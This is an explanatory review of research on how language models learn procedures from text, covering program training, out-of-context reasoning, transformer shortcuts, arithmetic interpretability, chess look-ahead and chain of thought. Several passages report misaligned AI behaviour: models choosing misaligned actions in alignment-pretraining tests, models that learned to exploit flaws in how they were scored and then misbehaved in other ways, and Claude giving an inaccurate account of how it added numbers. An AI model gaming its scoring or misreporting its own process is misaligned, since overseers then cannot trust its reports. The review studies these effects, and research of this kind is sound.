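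The order of training mattered too. When the researchers mixed all the material, the model needed to see each unpaired program more often to do as well. They suggest that the early training steps on source code are wasted because the model hasn't yet learned how code relates to results. The retroactive curriculum complicates this explanation, because models could later learn to use code they had seen earlier, so they had apparently stored it in a usable form. This worked mainly when the second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own successful attempts, rather than imitation of ready-made solutions. A Llama model with 1 billion weights trained with reinforcement learning did better than one with 8 billion trained by imitation.

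Similarly, accuracy on the unpaired Leetcode programs rose sharply after the first stage of the proactive curriculum, before the model had trained on their source code. The researchers assume that the model had seen all these well-known exercises in pretraining. If so, practice with some programs let it use what it already knew about others. Accuracy rose further after the model trained on the source code.

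The ciphers are a cleaner test of new material, because GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used for them, scored zero before training. It first learned from Leetcode exercises how code relates to its results, then trained on the ciphers' source code, and could afterwards encrypt text with reasonable accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also trained GPT-4o on worked encryptions. The source code covers all shifts equally, but most of these examples used shifts close to 13, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common in real text. The model trained on examples reached a higher peak accuracy, but its accuracy varied much more with the size of the shift.

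Models were still more reliable when the instruction was in the prompt than when they had seen it only in training. So they could run some procedures when prompted that they failed to run from memory, and the architecture doesn't explain those failures. When a model answers at once, though, recalling the instruction may take up several layers, which leaves fewer for carrying it out. A model that writes out its steps can avoid this by writing down the instruction first.

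### Written steps, code and plain language

Some models could run a stored program without writing anything before the answer. The Llama model with 1 billion weights could barely do this, but those with 3 and 8 billion had some ability, especially with short programs. When the models wrote out the steps first, accuracy was higher and fell more slowly as programs grew longer.

The researchers also defined programs that run two earlier programs in sequence. To run one of these, a model has to recall the combined definition and the definitions of both parts. The Llama models succeeded only sometimes, and only with written steps. GPT-4o had some success without them, but the researchers couldn't rule out hidden extra computation because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers.

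Llama-3.1-8B learned far more from Python code than from English sentences with the same meaning. This matters because nearly all descriptions of human thinking are in ordinary language. Cook and colleagues suggest that code sets out the steps more explicitly, but note that the base model had already trained heavily on code. In the revised paper, they report that learning from plain language improves with model size, and regard the gap as a matter of scale and representation rather than a fundamental limit.

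Code may be easier than plain language to learn from but no easier to carry out. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 40 kinds of algorithmic problem, using three methods. The models got 17.2% right when they reasoned in plain language and 17.4% when they wrote a program and then worked through it themselves. When a Python interpreter ran the same programs, accuracy rose to 48.8%. The models got no measurable benefit from code that they had to run themselves, which suggests that the advantage Cook and colleagues found lies in how training stores an instruction. The comparison with Cook and colleagues' work is loose because here the models wrote their own programs instead of receiving them.

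Tong and colleagues also found that in a third of all cases, the interpreter got the right answer by running the program and the model did not. In those cases, the model had written a correct description of the process but failed to follow it, even though the description was in its context.

### Stored text and usable knowledge

For arithmetic programs, Cook and colleagues showed the model each definition 30 times and varied the words around it. Without this variation, training on the definitions was much less effective. Two earlier sets of experiments found a similar effect with facts and simple instructions.

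In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied what they call out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training that isn't in the prompt. They invented seven chatbots and trained language models on descriptions of them. One, Pangolin, answers in German, and another, Aardvark, answers with the international calling code of the country the user mentions. The researchers then asked a model how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather, without mentioning German or letting the model reason in writing first.

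GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, scored at most 6% after training on 300 identical copies of each description, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attribute to noise in the automatic scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, none of which included examples of a chatbot's responses, accuracy rose to 17%. Adding demonstrations of other chatbots raised accuracy further, but only when the descriptions were paraphrased. The best score was 9% in a harder version, where a model had to combine one document stating that the company Latent made Pangolin with another stating that Pangolin answers in German.

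Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost as well as possible, but they improved much less at acting on them. This difference between the declarative and the execution loss appeared in a task as simple as replying in a familiar language.

Repeating identical text seems to affect where a network stores a fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university and three other facts. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the rest.

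A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text but answer only 9.7% of the questions. When trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in random order, it answered more than 96%. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tested which of the model's internal vectors contained each fact. With varied text, nearly all the facts about a person could be read from the vectors at the person's name. With a single version, the facts were spread over the words of the biography, so the name alone in a question wasn't enough for the model to recall them.

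Here too, practice answering questions about some people helped the model answer questions about others. When biographies and questions were mixed from the start of training, a model with one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about people it had never been asked about. Giving only some people several biographies also raised accuracy for everyone else. Real training text describes well-known procedures in many ways, so a model may be able to use them more easily than a procedure described only once.

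A model that can retrieve a fact may still be unable to use it. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took models that could state nearly everyone's birth date or field of study and trained them to answer simple questions about these facts. They gave each of 100 fields an arbitrary "luckiness" score, so that a model had to learn the ranking from examples. They compared the models' immediate answers with those given after writing down the relevant fact. The table shows the results for people who were not in the training questions.

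| Question | Guessing | At once | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? (trained on 10,000 people) | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Is the birth month even? (50,000 people) | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose birthday month is later? (50,000) | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Whose field is luckier? (50,000) | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier? (50,000) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

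Classifying the twelve months as odd or even takes only twelve facts, but the model needed thousands of examples to learn to answer directly. Its accuracy at comparing fields stayed close to chance, even when the model was larger and had 2.5 million training examples. Training on a mixture of direct answers and answers that stated the fact first didn't help much when the model later had to answer directly.

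A table of 100 scores is small, and the theory of shallow circuits doesn't rule out looking up two of them in one pass. The architecture appears able to express this ability, but the ability appears hard to learn from this material. The model may retrieve the field only in its last layers, leaving no layers in which to compare it with anything. Writing the fact down makes it available to every layer of the next pass.

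The order of information in the training text also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on biographies that began with the person's name had near-zero accuracy when asked to identify the person from the details. This changed only when the training text put some of the details before the name. Berglund and colleagues found the same problem with invented mayors. A description that always gives a procedure's name before its steps may therefore be of little use when a problem calls for the procedure without naming it.

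### Procedures in ordinary training text

All these experiments use invented material and much less training than pretraining. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs that real models use procedures from ordinary text. For two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, they estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had affected each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

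The direct way to measure this would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the answers, which is far too expensive. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called an influence function:

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

In this formula, *f* measures how probable a particular answer is under the model, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ gives how much *f* changes when each weight changes slightly. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(x)$ does the same for the loss on document *x*. The matrix *H* describes how steeply the total training loss rises when the weights move, so its inverse gives more importance to weight changes that raise that loss only slightly. A document scores highly if emphasizing it slightly more in training would have made the answer more probable.

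For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although answers to many of the individual steps appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one question about the slope of a line also tended to influence its answers to others with different numbers. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for every slope question included some that gave the method as a formula or as code.

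This suggests that the models had learned methods instead of looking up answers. It is weaker evidence on whether descriptions alone were enough, because many of the influential documents contained worked arithmetic with other numbers, and Ruis and colleagues count both general descriptions and applications of a method as procedural knowledge. Ordinary text contains both descriptions and applications of the same methods, much like the paired programs of Cook and colleagues. The models also wrote out their steps, so the results apply to written reasoning, not to answers produced in one pass.

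Ruis and colleagues point out that they could search only a small sample of the pretraining text, so the documents with the greatest influence on reasoning might be rare and missing from it. They consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant and had consistent effects across similar questions.

### Dispositions and capacities

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation of the chatbot experiment, which is that GPT-3 had already learned German in pretraining. The descriptions taught it when to use German, and a paraphrase such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" contains hardly any information about the language. Training can change a model's disposition without adding a capacity. A model has the capacity to do something if it can do it under suitable conditions, such as when the prompt asks for it, and its disposition is how likely it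 is to do it in a given situation.

The change can still have large effects. Berglund and colleagues trained another model, LLaMA-7B, on the chatbot descriptions and then rewarded it for writing film reviews. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a review in German earned an extra 10, though the prompt was in English and didn't mention the bonus. After 500 training steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A second model, trained on the same documents without the descriptions of Pangolin, never learned to earn the bonus. The descriptions made a familiar behaviour likely enough to be tried, and the reward then reinforced it.

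More recent work has tested whether documents about AI systems affect how a model behaves when it acts as one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, roughly 1% of the training text was added documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems that behaved well or badly in difficult situations.

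The researchers then presented each model with situations, such as designing a successor model, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which they classed as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers intended. One set of questions came from articles and another from textbooks. The additional documents covered only the situations in the set from articles.

| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
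|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The increase from 45% to 51% is weak evidence, since a model choosing at random would score 50%, and the rate did not increase in the other situations. The fall to 9% and 6% is much more convincing. Part of the difference also remained after further training for safety and helpfulness. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

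*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result from 2025, in which models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored also began to misbehave in other ways. Documents written to break the association between exploiting such flaws and being bad prevented this other misbehaviour.

These results matter for predicting how models will behave, but they don't show that text can add a new kind of computation. Tice and colleagues had every model read a situation and pick one of two given answers. They designed the questions to measure tendencies without requiring advanced capabilities, and they included multiple-choice questions in every model's training so that the format would be familiar. Some models may have learned from the documents to recognise the aligned option more reliably, which would be new knowledge, but choosing that option doesn't require a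 longer chain of steps than choosing the other.

The invented programs are harder to classify. No model could compute a Blaankle before training on the source code, so the text gave the models more than a new inclination. But they could already double a number and drop a minus sign. Cook and colleagues don't claim that their training confers new reasoning abilities. They describe it as a way to teach new algorithms made up of basic operations the model already understands. The description specifies which operations to use and in what order, but the model must already be able to perform them.

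We would have clear evidence that a description had added a capacity if a model failed with the description in its prompt, even with room to write out the steps, but succeeded after training on that description alone. None of these experiments showed such a case. Cook and colleagues compared the two conditions in *Programming by Backprop*, and the models did better with the instruction in the prompt.

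## What does a model learn when it cannot run the process described?

Any computation that makes the right token more probable lowers the training loss, regardless of the steps it takes. If the process described in the text needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, no set of weights can carry it out in one pass, so the network can only learn some other computation. Even when the process would fit, the network may learn an easier computation first.

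Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe when another computation can do the same job. Let *f* be the step that combines the old state of a changing situation with a new input to give the new state. A substitute is a function *g* that gets the final state from all the inputs at once. For a starting state $q_0$ and three inputs $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, this means

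$$g(q_0, u_1, u_2, u_3) = f(f(f(q_0, u_1), u_2), u_3)$$

Whether a layer can compute such a *g* depends on *f*.

Mozer and colleagues also give an example of a substitute from a children's game, in which one player thinks of a number between 1 and 100 and answers "higher" or "lower" to the other's guesses. A model can play without choosing a number, as long as each new answer, combined with its earlier ones, leaves at least one number possible. The guesser can't tell the difference. When they tried the game with Gemini 3 (Fast), it answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies.

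A different computation can therefore do as well as the original process or much worse. The table lists four possible outcomes for a network that learns to add two whole numbers.

| Outcome | What the network might do | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact substitute | Work out all the carries at once | Always |
| Limited substitute | Look up the sum in a stored table of pairs below 100 | For every pair below 100 |
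| Statistical approximation | Combine many rough rules | Usually, with scattered errors |
| Guessing | Give a number of plausible size | By luck |

An exact substitute and a limited one look the same until someone tests the network beyond the limit. A network can also combine several substitutes. For example, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained on a task with four cups and a dial computed part of the answer almost perfectly and guessed the rest.

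### Counting instead of keeping track

Suppose a light is off, and someone follows a list of 100 instructions, each of which is either "flip the switch" or "leave it". The obvious way to work out whether the light ends up on is to go down the list and keep track of its state. Counting the flips also works, because two flips cancel each other wherever they come in the list. If the count is odd, the light ends up on.

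The light is a simple automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a single transformer layer can count the flips. Attention adds them up by giving all the instructions equal weight, and the feedforward network then determines whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps it replaces. They look only for shortcuts with layers of moderate width, which rules out a stored table of answers.

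Some shortcuts work even when the order of steps matters. Suppose someone walks along a corridor of four squares, starting at the left end, and stays put whenever a wall is in the way. Four steps right and one step left take them to squares 2, 3, 4, 4 and 3. Subtracting left steps from right steps would wrongly put them on square 4, because the fourth step right had no effect. A model can still avoid following the whole walk by finding the last moment the walker stood at a wall and counting only from there. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to do this, whatever the length of the corridor. In a network they trained on such walks, some attention heads (the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights) picked out the most recent contact with a wall.

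The general result uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows that automata can be split into simpler parts, much as whole numbers factor into primes. If an automaton contains no unsolvable group, the parts are all counters and memory cells, and a transformer can run them with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the length of the input. The automaton for the five cups does contain such a group, so the known shortcut for it is still to combine moves in pairs, which takes more layers for longer games.

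Liu and colleagues then tested whether transformers learn shortcuts in training. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, including the reshuffling of five objects. Each training sequence had 100 random inputs, with the correct state given after each one. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks can't have stored the answers, because they were trained on at most a million sequences and about 10³⁰ are possible for the light switch alone. But training was unstable, and some networks lost accuracy as it continued. The researchers could work out how only a few simple networks computed their answers.

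The networks did much worse outside the training range. On average, half of the light-switch instructions in training were flips, so about 99.8% of full 100-instruction lists had between 35 and 65 flips, and lists with 80 were extremely rare. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of flips in the test lists, accuracy fell and was poor for counts that had been rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on lists longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older type of network that passes a state from each input to the next, made no mistakes in either test.

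The step-by-step process has only four cases to learn, since the light is on or off and the instruction is to flip it or leave it. Nearly every training list contains all four many times. The shortcut uses a count, which the original process never does, and the network has to learn whether each value of the count is odd. Counting is in theory an exact substitute for the step-by-step process, but the transformers learned only a limited version.

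Shortcuts also seem to require more information in the training data. When Liu and colleagues gave the correct state at only some of the steps, the transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution for five objects, while the LSTM did as well as before. Transformers that wrote down each state and had attention that favored recent text did learn the step-by-step method and remained accurate on longer lists.

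### Adding without carrying

A single forward pass can perform addition, so limits on depth don't explain why a model would fail to learn it. They also don't determine which method of addition the model learns.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it answered simple questions. In one example, the model added 36 and 59 correctly without writing any steps. The researchers found that it computed a rough value for the sum and the exact last digit in parallel, then combined them.

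This combination makes carrying unnecessary. Suppose the rough route gives 92 and the other route gets a last digit of 5 from 6 + 9. The answer is then 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This works whenever the rough value is off by less than 5. Unless the network had more routes for the digits in between, the method would be hard to extend to long numbers, because the rough value of a ten-digit sum would also have to be within 5 of the correct answer.

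When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, but it isn't the method they had found inside the network. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, whereas it has to learn mental arithmetic directly and develops its own methods. If so, the descriptions in the training text taught the model how to describe carrying, but not how to add.

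This is good evidence that a model can learn a description and a process separately, but it comes from one model and a simple task. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it reveals may come from the tools. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes tracing the steps in a replacement model, where a component that is easier to interpret approximates the feedforward networks. The method might therefore have missed some carrying.

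Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four other models with a different method and also found no sign of the school procedure. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each of 16 middle and late layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance on each of the four basic operations.

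The researchers could match 91% of these units to simple rules. One unit became active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range more probable. Others responded to features such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer. For 226 − 68, the range leaves 31 candidates, and adding a rule that fixed the last digit as 8 would still leave 158, 168 and 178. The model gives the right answer if the combined effect of all the rules makes it the most probable. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work in no particular order.

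Disabling all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It had less effect on other problems. Several rules support the answer to each problem, so accuracy didn't fall to zero.

The model's ordinary mistakes are also consistent with a bag of heuristics. Problems it got wrong had no fewer relevant rules than those it got right, but the rules gave the right answer slightly less total support. The bag of heuristics is therefore a statistical approximation, with no clear boundary between the sums the model can and can't do. The researchers also examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training. They found that the rules built up gradually and saw no sign that a proper algorithm had come first.

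The way these models tokenise numbers may be part of the reason. Llama3-8B receives any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that carrying works on. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that tokenise each digit separately might give different results. The researchers also looked for patterns a person would recognise, so they could have missed others.

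In both studies, the models used a different process from the one described in schoolbooks. Llama3-8B still made mistakes on numbers of up to three digits, so it had not learned an exact substitute, such as working out all the carries at once, or at least did not use one reliably.

### Chess without search

Chess books tell players to look ahead by imagining a move, then the opponent's reply, then their own next move. Chess programs such as Stockfish search this way on a huge scale. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of Stockfish's skill a transformer could acquire from only the results of this search.

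The chess engine Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from 10 million games between people on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single computer process about 8,864 days. The largest network trained on them had 16 layers and 270 million weights. It received a position and one legal move, and learned to predict which of 128 bands contained Stockfish's estimate. To play, a program ran the network once for every legal move and chose the move with the highest predicted value, without trying out any sequence of moves.

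The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference: people tend to resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

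The network's characteristic failures don't all come from the lack of search:

- It could not recognise that a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Its input contained almost no information about earlier moves, so no weights could have solved this.
- It sometimes dithered in winning positions. Stockfish's estimates put every forced checkmate at 100%, so checkmate in three moves looked no better than checkmate in five, and the network could switch between plans until it threw away the win.
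- A chess master who examined its games found occasional tactical mistakes. These are the errors one would most expect from a player that can't check a line of moves.

The researchers worked around the first two problems during play. They had the program check for repetitions, and when the top five moves all looked almost certain to win, they let Stockfish choose among them. The ratings therefore reflect a little real search.

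Adding layers helped up to a point. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of weights, those with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues had noted that extra layers might let a network carry out more steps of a search internally. The improvement up to 16 layers is consistent with this, but deeper networks may be better for other reasons.

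### Looking ahead inside the network

A chess network without a search program could still look ahead within its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but they used only the network, a 15-layer transformer that proposes a move after one pass. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so they could see where on the board it stored information.

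The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the neural network Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, the square h4 should affect its choice, even though the rook doesn't move there until later.

The researchers made small changes to each position that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing its internal activity at one square with the activity from the changed position. When they did this in layer 10 for the square of the player's second move from now (h4 in the example), the odds of the right move fell as much as they would if its probability dropped from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square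 of the immediate move, the most influential square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero, in this head, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They then trained a small classifier to predict the later move from Leela's internal vectors. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a copy of the network with random weights.

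Together these results make a strong case that Leela looks ahead in some positions. Jenner and colleagues tested only a single line of play, so they could not say whether Leela compares several lines, as a search would. They chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. They don't know exactly how the mechanism works. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network of Ruoss and colleagues may look ahead too, since it has a similar design and strength, but nobody has shown this in the work described here.

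Later work on Leela supports but complicates the finding. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails in them or works normally but is overridden. It concludes, as its subtitle states, that learned priors (general expectations acquired in training) override look-ahead. A right or wrong move is therefore not proof of whether the network can look ahead.

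Leela learned this from games and searches by an earlier version, not from explanations in words. A network can evidently learn something like the process people describe from the results of that process alone, when its layers have room for a short version of the process and the results are hard to predict any other way.

### Does a substitute count as learning the process?

One can argue that a model has learned the process described even if it reaches the answers by a different method. Two pupils who add by different methods can both add, and a teacher who marks only the answers would pass both. Every description also leaves out details. "Keep a list of the cups in order" doesn't specify how to store the list, so many mechanisms would satisfy it. Combining the moves in pairs could be seen as another way of following the same game. Ruoss and colleagues take a similar view of their network,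 which they present as evidence that transformers can approximate algorithms in general and aren't merely statistical pattern recognisers.

The case against is that a process also determines what happens in new situations. Suppose the list for the light switch gains a third instruction, "turn the light off". Someone who goes through the list step by step needs only one extra rule, but someone who counts flips needs a new method, because only the flips after the last "off" now affect the result. Different methods also go wrong in different places. Anyone who believed Claude's account of its own addition would expect errors when it misses a carry, but the routes Anthropic found would produce errors when the rough value is too far off.

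A process here means a particular sequence of steps, so a network that uses a substitute has learned the function but not the process. If the substitute is exact, the difference hardly matters to someone who only needs the answers. It matters much more for the light-switch networks and the bag of heuristics, because their accuracy depends on how closely new problems resemble the training data. Leela is harder to classify. It seems to consider future moves when choosing the present one, as chess books recommend, but only a few moves ahead and only in some positions. It is reasonable to say that Leela has learned to look ahead, but not that it has learned to search as Stockfish does.

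## Does writing out the steps let a model run the process?

A model that writes down an intermediate result can use all its layers again for the next step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A network with a fixed number of layers *L* that writes *T* tokens before its answer can run a computation through as many as (*T* + 1) × *L* layers in sequence, and *T* can grow with the problem.

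### Five cups, one pass per move

Suppose a model has one token for each of the 60 reachable orders of the cups, and the prompt lists the same four moves as before. The model can then write the order after each move.

| Pass | Latest order in the text | Move to apply | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E | 1→2→3→1 | C A B D E |
| 2 | C A B D E | 3→4→5→3 | C A E B D |
| 3 | C A E B D | 1→4→2→1 | A B E C D |
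| 4 | A B E C D | 2→5→3→2 | A E D C B |

The model needs one pass for each move, so a game of 1,024 moves takes 1,024 passes. If it has to write out each order one cup at a time, it needs five times as many. Either way, the work in each pass stays small however long the game is.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that suitable weights exist for this game and for every other automaton. At each step, the newest token in the text is the latest order. Attention counts the orders written so far to identify the next move, then retrieves that move from the prompt. There are 1,200 combinations of an order and a move, and the feedforward network looks up the new order for the current one. The transformer in the proof answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether cup A ends up in place 1, so it needs one more pass at the end to give the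 answer.

Finding the right move is the delicate part. Attention computes averages, so a count of three comes out as the fraction 1/3, and the network has to compare such fractions across positions. Merrill and Sabharwal do this by turning each pair of numbers into a vector of length 1:

$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y)}{\lVert (x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y) \rVert}$$

The product $\phi(q,1)\cdot\phi(k,1)$ is 1 exactly when the counts *q* and *k* are equal. For counts of 2 and 3 it is about 0.99, but for 99 and 100 it is less than 1 by about five billionths. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention that picks the best match however small the margin. A real network that stores numbers in 16 bits would need another way to track its position in a long list. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their constructions don't show that training would find such weights.

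### How much a chain of a given length adds

The same paper shows how the power of a transformer grows with the number of tokens it may write. In the table, *n* is the length of the input. The last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), which summarises such results.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only functions in TC0 |
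| About log *n* | At most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Any automaton, including the five cups |
| About *n*² | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm |
| No limit | Anything a computer program can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem for which a chain of about log *n* tokens would help. Li and colleagues explain why short chains add so little. A chain of ten tokens, each 0 or 1, has only 1,024 possible texts. A shallow circuit can check all of them at once, find the one the network would have written, and read off its answer. With 1,000 tokens there are about 10³⁰¹ possible texts, which is too many to check.

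For longer chains, Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with *T* written steps can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. Each token records the output of one gate. To write the next token, attention fetches the two values that feed the next gate, and the feedforward network combines them. The vectors that mark positions encode each gate's type and the source of its inputs. The chain therefore lets the network run the process, but in this construction the weights already contain the instructions for what to write next.

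They also trained small transformers on several tasks, including combining reshufflings of five objects. A model trained on a chain might do better only because the chain contains more information about the task, so the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. For five objects, only the models that read their chain back did well. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly around 20%, which is chance because every answer was a number from 1 to 5. On a task using a dial with seven positions, which a shallow circuit can solve, learning to predict the intermediate results was enough even for networks with few layers, as long as the inputs weren't too long.

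### Why traces are easier to learn from

A chain also makes some tasks easier to learn. Suppose a learner sees strings of 20 zeros and ones, each labeled by whether a hidden selection of the positions contains an odd number of ones. There are 1,048,576 possible selections, and knowing only part of the right one doesn't improve the learner's guesses. With *n* positions, gradient-based training needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps. If the examples also include the running result after each position, the learner can work out one position at a time, because a position belongs to the selection if the running result changes whenever that position holds a one.

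Malach (2023) turns this into a general theorem in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. Each token in a trace is a target when the model predicts it and an input when the model predicts later tokens. Training on a trace of *T* tokens therefore amounts to *T* small learning problems, each with its own correct answer.

The theorem applies even to linear predictors, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and pick the token with the highest total. A linear predictor can't determine in one step whether exactly one of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is 1. With one extra token it can. It first writes a token *z*, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and then computes

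$$x_1 + x_2 - 2z$$

The result is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Any program can be rewritten as a circuit of gates that a linear predictor can compute one by one. Malach concludes that, for any function a computer can compute efficiently, some set of traces would teach a linear predictor to approximate it.

The condition "some set of traces" is demanding because a person or program that can already run the process must write down its internal steps. The steps must be small enough for the model to predict every token from the question and the tokens before it. The length of a trace may be any fixed power of the program's running time, and Malach concedes that acquiring such data might be costly or even impossible. The predictor in the theorem also has separate weights for each position in a trace of fixed length, so the theorem guarantees nothing about problems longer than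 those in training.

Much writing about thought doesn't meet these conditions. A chess book that recommends looking three moves ahead describes the process but doesn't give a trace of it. Worked examples in textbooks often skip steps that a human reader can fill in.

Skipping steps shortens the trace but makes each prediction harder. For the hidden selection, a model that combines *k* positions at a time needs about *n/k* tokens, while the training needed to learn each step grows roughly as $(n/k)^k$. With 64 positions, combining two at a time takes 32 tokens, and the relative amount of training per step is about 1,000. Combining eight at a time takes 8 tokens, but the relative amount of training rises to about 17 million.

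Malach also trained a simple network without attention to multiply two four-digit numbers, using traces that spelled out the multiplication algorithm. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4, which wasn't trained specifically for this task. The training set contained three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers, so the result doesn't show that the network could multiply longer numbers. Good traces also weren't enough for every network, since a small transformer trained on the same kind of trace got only 72% of individual digits right.

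Traces also help large language models. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on records of Python functions running, taken from a collection of more than 1.5 million runs. The model correctly predicted the output of 49.3% of the functions in a standard test after training on inputs and outputs alone, and 78.7% after training to write the values of the variables at each line.

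### Small errors over many steps

Each written step is another chance to make a mistake. If the model gets a step wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability

$$(1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Success falls below 50% at |
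|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | 7 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 steps |

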